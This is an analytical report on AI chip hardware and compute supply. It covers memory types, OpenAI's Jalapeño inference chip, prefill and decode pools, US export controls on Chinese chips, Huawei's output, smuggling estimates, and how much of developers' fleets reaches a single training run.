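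**GDDR** is the memory used in graphics cards. It needs neither stacking nor advanced packaging, so it is cheaper and avoids two of the main bottlenecks in chip production. Its lower bandwidth matters little in prefill. A chip with the H100's 8-bit speed but only 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth would need to process about 550 tokens at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy, and a single long prompt provides that many. For a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, the chip would need 32 times as many tokens, or about 17,600, so it might have to process several prompts together. Nvidia announced a GDDR chip for prefill, Rubin CPX, in September 2025.

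GDDR cards are slower at inference as a whole. In CloudRift's test of GLM-4.6, eight RTX PRO 6000s had 34% of the throughput of eight H100s with 2,000 tokens of context. With 16,000 tokens, the figure rose to 58%, perhaps because each RTX PRO 6000 has 16 gigabytes more memory than an H100.

**LPDDR**, the low-power memory used in phones and laptops, has high capacity but low bandwidth. It is too slow for generating tokens quickly for many users, but it works well for storing idle caches. While an agent waits for a program to finish, the system can move the agent's cache from HBM to LPDDR. Grace's LPDDR can deliver the 4.5-gigabyte cache of a 128,000-token conversation with Kimi K2.6 in roughly 9 milliseconds, while recomputing it would occupy one GB200 for more than a second. Some companies also plan to use LPDDR as the main memory of an inference chip. Qualcomm announced one with 768 gigabytes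 in October 2025.

SRAM is fast because it sits on the processor itself, but there it takes up space that could hold arithmetic units. The newer Groq chip has about 0.5 gigabytes of SRAM, so holding the weights of Kimi K2.6 still takes 1,000 chips. The caches for 100 conversations of 128,000 tokens each bring the total to 950 gigabytes, enough to fill about 4,100 of the earlier Groq chips or 22 Cerebras processors, each of which occupies an entire silicon wafer. Four GB300s could hold the same data.

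The speed advantage is much smaller than the bandwidth advantage. A Cerebras processor has about 6,000 times the H100's memory bandwidth. Golden and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with few simultaneous requests and found that Cerebras took 23% of the H100's time per token (a 4.4x speedup) and Groq took 30% (3.3x). In their calculations for a larger model, Cerebras offered the best combination of speed and energy use for small batches, but chips with HBM did better as batches grew.

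A Cerebras processor draws about 80% of its maximum power when idle, compared with 20% for Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. It must be busy 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a 32-chip H100 cluster. Groq needs about nine times the H100's chip area for the same arithmetic speed. SRAM chips therefore make most sense for steady traffic from customers who will pay for fast answers. Cerebras (2025) advertises 1,000 to 3,000 tokens per second, compared with 50 to 100 for GPU services when its comparison began.

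### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom for inference only. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that the chip uses the same generation of HBM as Rubin and has a memory bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes per second, almost twice that of a GB300. Jalapeño's rated power is 700 watts.

OpenAI ran the tests behind the published results, and SemiAnalysis watched some of them in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with the GB200 and GB300 on three open models. At the highest throughput, Jalapeño produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt. Its fastest response was 1.7 to 3.6 times quicker. On gpt-oss 120B it reached 1,459 tokens per second for one user, so a chip with HBM can match speeds that Cerebras advertises.

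OpenAI also reports 104 times the throughput per kilowatt on DeepSeek-R1 at 169 tokens per second per user, the highest speed the GB300 could reach.

On DeepSeek-R1, Jalapeño produces more tokens per watt than a GB300 but fewer per chip. Multiplying OpenAI's per-watt figures by each chip's rated power gives about 13,700 tokens per second for a Jalapeño and 16,500 for a GB300. OpenAI cares most about output per watt because electricity limits its data centres, but a forecaster who starts from the number of chips needs the per-chip figures.

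The comparison has other gaps. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* notes that OpenAI did not test Jalapeño against Vera Rubin, and that its peak advantage falls to about 1.5 times when the GB300 uses multi-token prediction. Jalapeño ran without that method, so its results could also improve. Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño with figures that Nvidia and CoreWeave had published for Rubin, and found that Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt and about the same per dollar. None of these tests used AgentX, whose long sessions put more strain on the system.

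OpenAI expects a limited number of systems in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of it at the end of the year. OpenAI will keep using chips from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras.

### Splitting prefill and decode

When the same chips do both prefill and decode, each new prompt interrupts answers already being generated for other users. Large services therefore divide their chips into two pools. One pool processes the prompt (prefill) and sends the resulting cache to the other, which generates the answer (decode). Patel and colleagues found that on Nvidia's chips this division gave more throughput at almost every speed, even with identical chips in both pools.

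The pools can also use different chips. Baseten suggests running prefill on H100s and decode on H200s, and a GDDR chip could replace the H100. In March 2026 Nvidia introduced a rack of 256 Groq chips to help Vera Rubin racks with decode. Splitting adds delay because the system must move every cache between pools. Sending 4.5 gigabytes at 50 gigabytes per second takes 90 milliseconds.

With identical chips, a company can move machines between the pools as demand changes. The need for this is large. In SemiAnalysis' GB200 tests, the best arrangement for very fast answers used 4 chips for prefill and 32 for decode, while the one with the highest throughput used 12 and 20. Specialised chips fix the proportions at the time of purchase:

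**requests per second = the lesser of (prefill capacity ÷ new input tokens per request) and (decode capacity ÷ output tokens per request)**

Suppose a fleet can process 40 million input tokens per second and generate 2 million output tokens per second, and each answer has 1,000 tokens.

| Request | Prefill could serve | Decode could serve | Idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 new input tokens | 5,000 per second | 2,000 per second | 60% of prefill |
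| 40,000 new input tokens | 1,000 per second | 2,000 per second | 50% of decode |
| 128,000 input tokens, 95% already in the cache | 6,250 per second | 2,000 per second | 68% of prefill |

The example keeps decode capacity constant, although in practice longer contexts would reduce it. Even so, the same fleet can be short of either type of chip, depending on how people use it.

OpenAI built Jalapeño for both prefill and decode. At the chip's presentation, ServeTheHome reports, the company argued that shifting workloads leave specialised chips idle, and idle chips still draw power. The rise of agents supports this argument, because cache reuse has greatly changed the ratio of prefill to decode. A company with a large, predictable workload could still save money with specialised chips.

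Specialised chips make a single fleet total less useful for estimating training compute. A total in H100-equivalents counts the arithmetic of a prefill chip or a Jalapeño in full, although neither is meant to train models. Forecasters should subtract such chips before estimating the share of a fleet that one pre-training run can use. The chips could still contribute to reinforcement learning by generating attempts, the job that occupied at least 80% of the chips in Beam's main run.

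## Export controls and Chinese chips as a test case

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, whose slower connections kept it within the limits. A year later BIS dropped the connection test and based its limits only on arithmetic performance. The new limits allowed a chip that was poor at pre-training but very good at decode.

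### The H20

The October 2023 rules set thresholds for total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed multiplied by bit width, and performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The strictest licence requirement starts at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if the density is at least 5.92. A second tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The density test stops a company from selling several small, fast chips in place of one large one.

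Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368 on a die of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9. Both figures are just below the second tier's thresholds. Neither threshold covers memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more memory than the H100 has.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 as share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | 1,979 | 296 | 15% |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.35 | 4.0 | 119% |
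| Memory, GB | 80 | 96 | 120% |
| 8-bit ridge point, operations per byte | 590 | 74 | 13% |

For pre-training, the H20 is a weak chip however well engineers program it. DeepSeek's H800s each sustained 343 trillion operations per second while training DeepSeek-V3, more than the H20's 8-bit peak and over twice its 16-bit peak.

In decode, however, the H20 is faster than the H100. Running the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example, it can give a single user 57 tokens per second, compared with 48 on an H100. It also has 26 gigabytes free for caches, enough for 20 conversations of about 4,000 tokens, compared with seven on the H100. With all 20 running, it produces about 830 tokens per second, almost three times the H100's total. The arithmetic for each step takes less than half as long as reading the memory, so the H20's missing arithmetic units don't slow it down.

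Prefill is slower on the H20 than on the H100. An 8,000-token prompt takes at least 3.8 seconds on an H20 and at least 0.6 seconds on an H100. The H20 therefore works best when another chip handles the prompts, or when most of the input is already in the cache.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. It counts them as 224,000 H100e, but adds that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference. Measured by memory bandwidth, they equal 1.8 million H100s. At the end of 2025, they made up about 1% of the world's arithmetic capacity and 8% to 9% of its memory bandwidth.

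### How the rules came to cover memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* first restricted memory in December 2024. The rule requires a licence to send HBM to China if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, as every stack then in production did. It was aimed at Chinese chipmakers, who need HBM for both training and inference chips. Memory already packaged with a processor was exempt, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20.

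In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This was the first limit aimed at decode. Nvidia sold no H20s in China the following quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, though it sold about $650 million worth elsewhere.

Policy then loosened in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government (JD Supra). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials now review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit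 covers ordinary graphics memory as well as HBM.

The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and 4,800 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. AMD's MI325X is much closer to the limits, with a TPP of 20,800 and 6,000 gigabytes per second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. A B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and 8,000 gigabytes per second. An H200 has 6.7 times the arithmetic performance of an H20 but only 1.2 times the bandwidth, so the change helped Chinese training far more per chip than Chinese decode.

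The January rule also limits volume. An exporter must show that the total TPP of a product shipped to China is no more than half the total shipped to American users. Because the chips being compared are identical, a limit on total bandwidth or units would allow the same number of chips. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg report that China could receive up to a million H200s, but estimates that Nvidia had sold only about 1.3 million worldwide by the end of 2025. Even if all of those had gone to American users, the rule would have allowed only 650,000 to China, so American sales would have to grow before shipments could reach a million.

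Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses this. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American-owned buyers.

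The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s, or 200 GB300s counted at their highest TPP score. With 758 H800s, DeepSeek would have needed 146 days to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, so larger models are hard to train below the limit. How much inference the limit allows depends on the chip. Under the simplified assumptions used earlier for Kimi K2.6, 758 H100s could serve about 2,900 long conversations at once, while 200 GB300s could serve about 9,900.

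| Date | Threshold | Work it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800, or less for dense chips | Pre-training and prefill |
| December 2024 | HBM above 2 GB/s per mm² | Chinese production of chips for training and decode |
| April 2025 | The H20's memory or connection bandwidth | Decode |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review below a TPP of 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s, up to half of US shipments | Opens training and decode on H200-class chips |
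| November 2026 | 12 million TPP of rented capacity per data centre | Large training runs and large services abroad |

### Which capacity matters

The case for restricting bandwidth is that developers now use chips heavily to generate text. Reasoning models write long answers, and generating attempts takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning. Suppose that on H100s, generation takes 70% of the time in a reinforcement learning step and is limited by bandwidth, while adjusting the weights takes the other 30%. Moving generation to H20s and keeping the rest on H100s would shorten the step by about 11%. A developer with few fast chips could therefore use H20s for most of the work.

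An H20 is much less useful to a developer who has no other chips. Doing both parts of that step on H20s would take 2.6 times as long as on H100s, because the weight adjustments slow down almost sevenfold. Reinforcement learning also starts from a pre-trained model, and pre-training depends on arithmetic speed. This supports keeping TPP as the basis for the main limit, at least for a government most worried about new frontier models.

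The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes a related case against selling H200s. It estimates that selling China three million of them in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and would help Chinese developers catch up with leading American models. The January cap would allow that many sales only if American users had received six million H200s, three times as many as Nvidia had made by the end of 2025.

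Others doubt that the limits work at all. Geopolitechs reports a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the limits. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that comparing single chips misses what Huawei can achieve by connecting many of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 Ascend 910C chips, which together have about 1.6 times the 8-bit-equivalent arithmetic throughput and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of a rack of 72 GB300s.

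Better systems don't increase the supply of chips, however, and CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many as the Nvidia rack. In the discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a contributor to *AI 2027* estimates that the system is about half as cost-efficient as American companies' hardware and that American investment is four to five times China's. Those figures imply an eight- to tenfold gap in new capacity. The contributor also gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 if it masters the most advanced chipmaking machines.

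Software is another difficulty. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers couldn't get a run to finish. Training on Chinese chips is possible, though. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE on Ascends, and Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If those chips matched the 910C, the cluster would equal about 38,000 H100s, more than Meta used for Llama 3 405B.

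### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It calculates the 2026 figure from the memory available for each type of chip.

| Chip | Output in 2026 | Memory | H100s by arithmetic | H100s by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Probably similar to LPDDR, likely Chinese-made | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 0.8 | 1.0 |
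| 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM for 240,000, smuggled HBM for the rest | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The two 950 chips share the same processor. The 950PR has 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and an 8-bit ridge point of about 625, even higher than the H100's. Huawei sells it for prefill. The 950DT has 4 terabytes per second and a ridge point of 250, which suits decode better. Huawei can therefore keep its scarce HBM for decode, which needs it most.

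The total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. This is only a partial check on the method, because half the total comes from a press report of Huawei's plans for the 950PR.

According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM shortly before the December 2024 limit took effect. If Huawei got 80% of them, it had 166 million gigabytes. Assuming that one package in five fails, making 300,000 older 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs used up 122 million gigabytes, and the remaining 45 million is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei also used smuggled HBM in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000, bringing the total to the 430,000 in the table.

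The stockpile should run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese memory makers, chiefly CXMT. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, which would be roughly 1% of Nvidia's output, or 3.2% if measured by bandwidth.

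Over those years, the gap comes less from memory supply and more from how much arithmetic the chips do per gigabyte of memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much arithmetic from each gigabyte. By 2028 its memory advantage falls to 11 times, but its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte rises to 9 times as its processors improve. More Chinese memory alone would therefore not close the gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei's chips to improve substantially by 2030 but think the company is unlikely to catch up.

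### The Horinger data centre

Researchers can use satellite images to check where Huawei's chips go. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building, estimated how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much computing equipment the building could power.

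Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Signs of use included water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured smears around fans, caused by the blades moving as the satellite took the picture. Three buildings appeared to be running. Cottier and Bye assumed they held the chips Huawei was selling about four months earlier. Their estimate was 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

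The central estimate is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, and the top of the interval is about 12%. The images give much more direct evidence of the number of buildings and their cooling capacity than of the number of chips, because the contents of the racks can't be seen from outside. One campus also doesn't show China's total capacity, although a broad search found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it.

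Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100e by early 2028. Another building should open then, with space for 100,000 chips, assumed to be 950DTs. At the area's reported rack occupancy of 76%, the new building would add about 37,000 H100e. Measured by memory bandwidth, it would add the equivalent of about 91,000 H100s, so its contribution to decode could be more than twice its H100e figure.

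### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, but its range extends to 1.6 million. At that upper end, smuggled chips would have provided more than twice the arithmetic capacity of all the chips Huawei had sold by then.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites a newer estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about 1.1 million H100s. The H100e figure would be higher if many of the chips were Blackwells, which do more arithmetic per watt. The two estimates are compatible, especially since the newer one covers most of an additional year.

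Customs data can't settle the matter. The $3.2 billion mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records covers servers priced at $80,000 to $150,000 each, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October. A server with eight H100s would cost about $280,000 at $35,000 per GPU, so many of these machines may have held fewer or cheaper chips, or importers may have understated their value. The earlier estimate of 90,000 H100s is therefore less certain than the dollar amount.

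*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports black-market prices of up to $2.8 million for a B300 rack, while Nvidia was also limiting its cloud partners' rentals to Chinese customers. The high prices could come from better enforcement, stronger demand or both, but they suggest that Chinese companies can't get all the chips they want through smuggling and renting. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls.

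The November rule may also change where Chinese companies train and run their models. SemiAnalysis expects them to move training to China and run inference abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. In that case, the number of chips inside China would be a better measure of their training capacity than of how many users they can serve.

### China's share in different units

Huawei's expected output in 2026 looks very different depending on the unit of measurement. The bandwidth and capacity figures below are based on Epoch AI's production mix and an assumed 288 gigabytes of memory per Nvidia chip.

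| Measure | Huawei's 2026 output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 25% |
| Memory capacity | About 11% |
| Memory bandwidth | About 6% |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 4% |

The H20 makes the largest difference to China's total when chips are rated by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of legal purchases to Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei, Cambricon and smuggling gives about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 9% of the world total. Rating the H20s by bandwidth and every other Chinese-held chip by arithmetic raises the total to 3.4 million, or about 16% of the world's memory bandwidth. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because Huawei's 910C and Nvidia's older A100 also rate higher by bandwidth than by arithmetic.

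Neither percentage measures what China can do with one model. The 1.5 million H20s would add little to a large pre-training run, but they could generate answers for a very large number of users or sample attempts for reinforcement learning. An estimate of Chinese pre-training capacity should therefore start from the 9% and subtract the H20s, which leaves about 8%. An estimate of decode capacity should start from 16% or more and allow for weaker software on the Chinese chips.

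## How much of the world's chips reach one training run

### From sale to use

About 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running by then in Epoch AI's reference case, which assumes a one-quarter lag between sale and use.

The lag is mainly the time it takes server makers to build the chips into servers, and data centre operators to then install the servers and connect them to power and cooling. Epoch AI assumes a total lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, but has little direct evidence for it.

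Some chips have taken longer. Overheating reportedly delayed many installations of GB200 racks by months in early 2025, even after cloud companies had received them. Electricity shortages can cause the same delay. Rented capacity can also arrive slowly. Meta agreed in 2025 to rent $14.2 billion of computing from CoreWeave, or about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each provided more than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue, so Meta was paying at most $800 million a year, about a third of the full rate. This delay is measured from the contract rather than the sale of the chips, so it may include time before Nvidia delivered any.

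A very long lag across the whole industry is unlikely, because companies that can't install their chips eventually stop buying more. They may stockpile for a while to secure supply, but steady growth in Nvidia's sales suggests that no severe backlog lasted long.

Applying one typical lag to every chip also underestimates how many are running when some chips start much sooner than others. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, two thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start work at once. If the stock triples every year, as it did in 2025, 56% of the chips sold are running. Assuming a one-year delay for every chip gives 33%, and assuming the average delay of eight months gives 48%.

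### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only large developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting gigawatts into H100e requires knowing the mix of chips and how much power each chip draws.

An H100 or H200 draws about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, and a GB200 draws about 2,090. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 148 Hopper chips for every 100 Blackwells. For a group of 248 chips in that proportion:

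- **Power:** 148 × 1,453 + 100 × 2,090 watts = 0.424 megawatts
- **Computing power:** 148 × 1 + 100 × 2.53 = 401 H100e
- **Computing power per megawatt:** 401 ÷ 0.424 = about 945 H100e
- **OpenAI's fleet:** 945 × 1,900 megawatts = 1.8 million H100e

Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million. It includes some older, less efficient A100s and allows for uncertainty in each input.

Depending on the chip mix, the same 1.9 gigawatts could power Hoppers totaling 1.3 million H100e or GB200s totaling 2.3 million. Epoch AI infers the mix from Nvidia's sales, so the lag between sale and use affects this calculation too. A longer lag means fewer Blackwells in the fleet and less computing power per watt.

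The estimate could also be wrong because it is unclear what OpenAI meant by "gigawatts". Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably meant the power of the computing equipment alone. If the figure also covered cooling and other building services, the fleet could be up to about 30% smaller.

Spending provides a separate check on the estimates from power. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the rate of spending at the end of each year and divides it by the rental price of an H100e. This gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

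### The five largest developers

Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer (2026) estimates the capacity available to each developer, whether owned or rented. Temporarily idle chips count as in use. The table's central estimates and 90% intervals come from the explorer's September 2026 launch.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity it disclosed |
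| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company filings and satellite images |

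The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI account for 3.5 million of that, which is consistent with Epoch AI's earlier finding that the three probably had fewer than 4 million. Much of the remainder goes to other cloud customers, smaller developers, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

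The Anthropic estimate starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, so Epoch AI uses a wide range for the figure. Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably made up about half of Anthropic's capacity, and they do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newer chips. But raising their assumed share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimated total by only 15%. There is a bigger discrepancy between power and spending. Anthropic had 74% as much power as OpenAI, according to the memo, but reportedly spent 42% as much on computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them.

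Google's chip total is easier to estimate than DeepMind's share of it. Google owned about 5 million H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of them were running. Google said that about half of its machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of that half, for business customers who use its Gemini models, and 57% of the other half, for research and consumer products. Together these make up 46% of the running capacity, or 1.58 million H100e.

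Both percentages are largely guesses, and they fit poorly with other evidence. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training and research alone took 40% of Google's capacity. If none of that was in the cloud half, only 10% was left for consumer Gemini, Google's advertising systems and all its other internal uses. Meta's split is also uncertain. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running, and Epoch AI's interval for the share used by Meta's AI lab is 33% to 81%.

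SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two well-documented data centres in Memphis. The company says Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips. Colossus 2 added 110,000 GB200s by October 2025, bringing the two sites to 554,000 H100e. SpaceX didn't disclose exactly when the next 110,000 chips came online. Satellite images suggest they weren't running in January 2026, but Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that some were already running at the end of December. Its documentation gives a total of 635,000 H100e, slightly higher than the total in the launch table.

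Permits for generators or substations can also show how much power a company plans to use, sometimes before construction starts, but not how much it uses today.

A developer's share of the world's chips also changes over time. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, so OpenAI's share rose by about a third. A forecast that assumes a constant share would miss this increase.

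### What Anthropic's filings add

Anthropic published its first accounts in October 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. It spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It spent $9.9 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). About $5.0 billion of the third-quarter spending went on short-term capacity, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than its long-term contracts.

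The difference in price affects the estimated number of chips. Epoch AI puts long-term contracts signed by Meta in 2025 at $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour. Google's agreement to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month works out at about $4.50 per H100e-hour, if the chips are Blackwells. If Anthropic paid $1.50 for its long-term capacity and $4.50 for the rest, its third-quarter bill would have covered about 2.0 million H100e, with half the money going to the quarter of capacity priced at $4.50. At $1.50 for all of it, the same bill would have covered 3.0 million. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the bill includes other infrastructure and rental prices rose during 2026.

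This calculation is necessary because Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of its contracted capacity suppliers have delivered or how much is in use (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*). It usually signs contracts 12 to 18 months ahead. It is also starting to lease equipment directly, which spreads the cost over time in its accounts, so future bills may be a poorer guide to the size of its fleet.

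Large commitments don't guarantee chips. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) finds that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or come with termination rights. Only $4.3 billion of that is due by the end of September 2027. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are already in effect, but from 2027 either company can end them with 90 days' notice, which is less time than many large training runs take.

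### Research and serving customers

Developers divide their chips between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and inference for customers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, nearly three quarters of its reported cloud bill. In 2025, OpenAI's split was roughly even. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion (60%) on R&D computing and $2.7 billion (40%) on inference in 2025, according to figures from The Information that Epoch AI uses.

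Anthropic's 2026 accounts don't make clear how the split has changed. Sacra puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year and notes that this includes more than the cost of serving customers.

Anthropic's accounts show that inference became cheaper relative to revenue. In 2025 the company spent 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion would have required $10.2 billion of inference, more than its entire computing bill. Inference would have taken about half the bill if the cost had fallen to 30 cents, and more than three quarters if it had fallen to 45 cents. Estimates of how many chips Anthropic had left for research therefore depend heavily on a profit margin that outsiders don't know.

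### The share that goes to final runs

Less than half of R&D computing goes into final training runs, the ones that produce released models. Developers use the rest for work such as testing ideas at small scale, generating synthetic data and training models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate the final runs' share for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from documents the companies published before going public, and they use an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

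| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies disclosed their R&D spending but not the cost of each run. Denain and Wu estimate that cost from the operations needed to train each model:

**cost = operations ÷ (peak FLOP/s × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour**

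A training run of 10²⁴ operations on H800s at 25% utilisation takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu match each company's spending to the models it released about three months later, because developers pay for a model before they release it.

If utilisation were twice the assumed figure, the runs' cost and their share would both be half as large. MiniMax's share also depends on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though this is too low because the R&D total still includes research on them. Z.ai reported only its payments to outside computing providers, so any research on its own machines would lower its share.

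Final runs took less than a quarter of R&D spending at companies of very different sizes. Companies behind the frontier might spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy methods that others have tested, but this is less certain. MiniMax fits the idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it.

### Down to one run

A training run that lasts less than a year uses a larger share of the fleet while it runs than its share of the year's chip time. For example, a run that takes 10% of a year's R&D chip time and lasts four months uses 30% of the year's average R&D fleet during those months.

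The table applies this to OpenAI in 2025. It assumes that half the fleet did R&D, that final runs took 10% of the year's R&D chip time, and that a single run used all of that 10%.

| Step | H100e | Share of chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| Sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 100% |
| Running, with a lag of one quarter | 16 million | 80% |
| Available to OpenAI | 1.74 million | 8.7% |
| Used for OpenAI's R&D | 870,000 | 4.4% |
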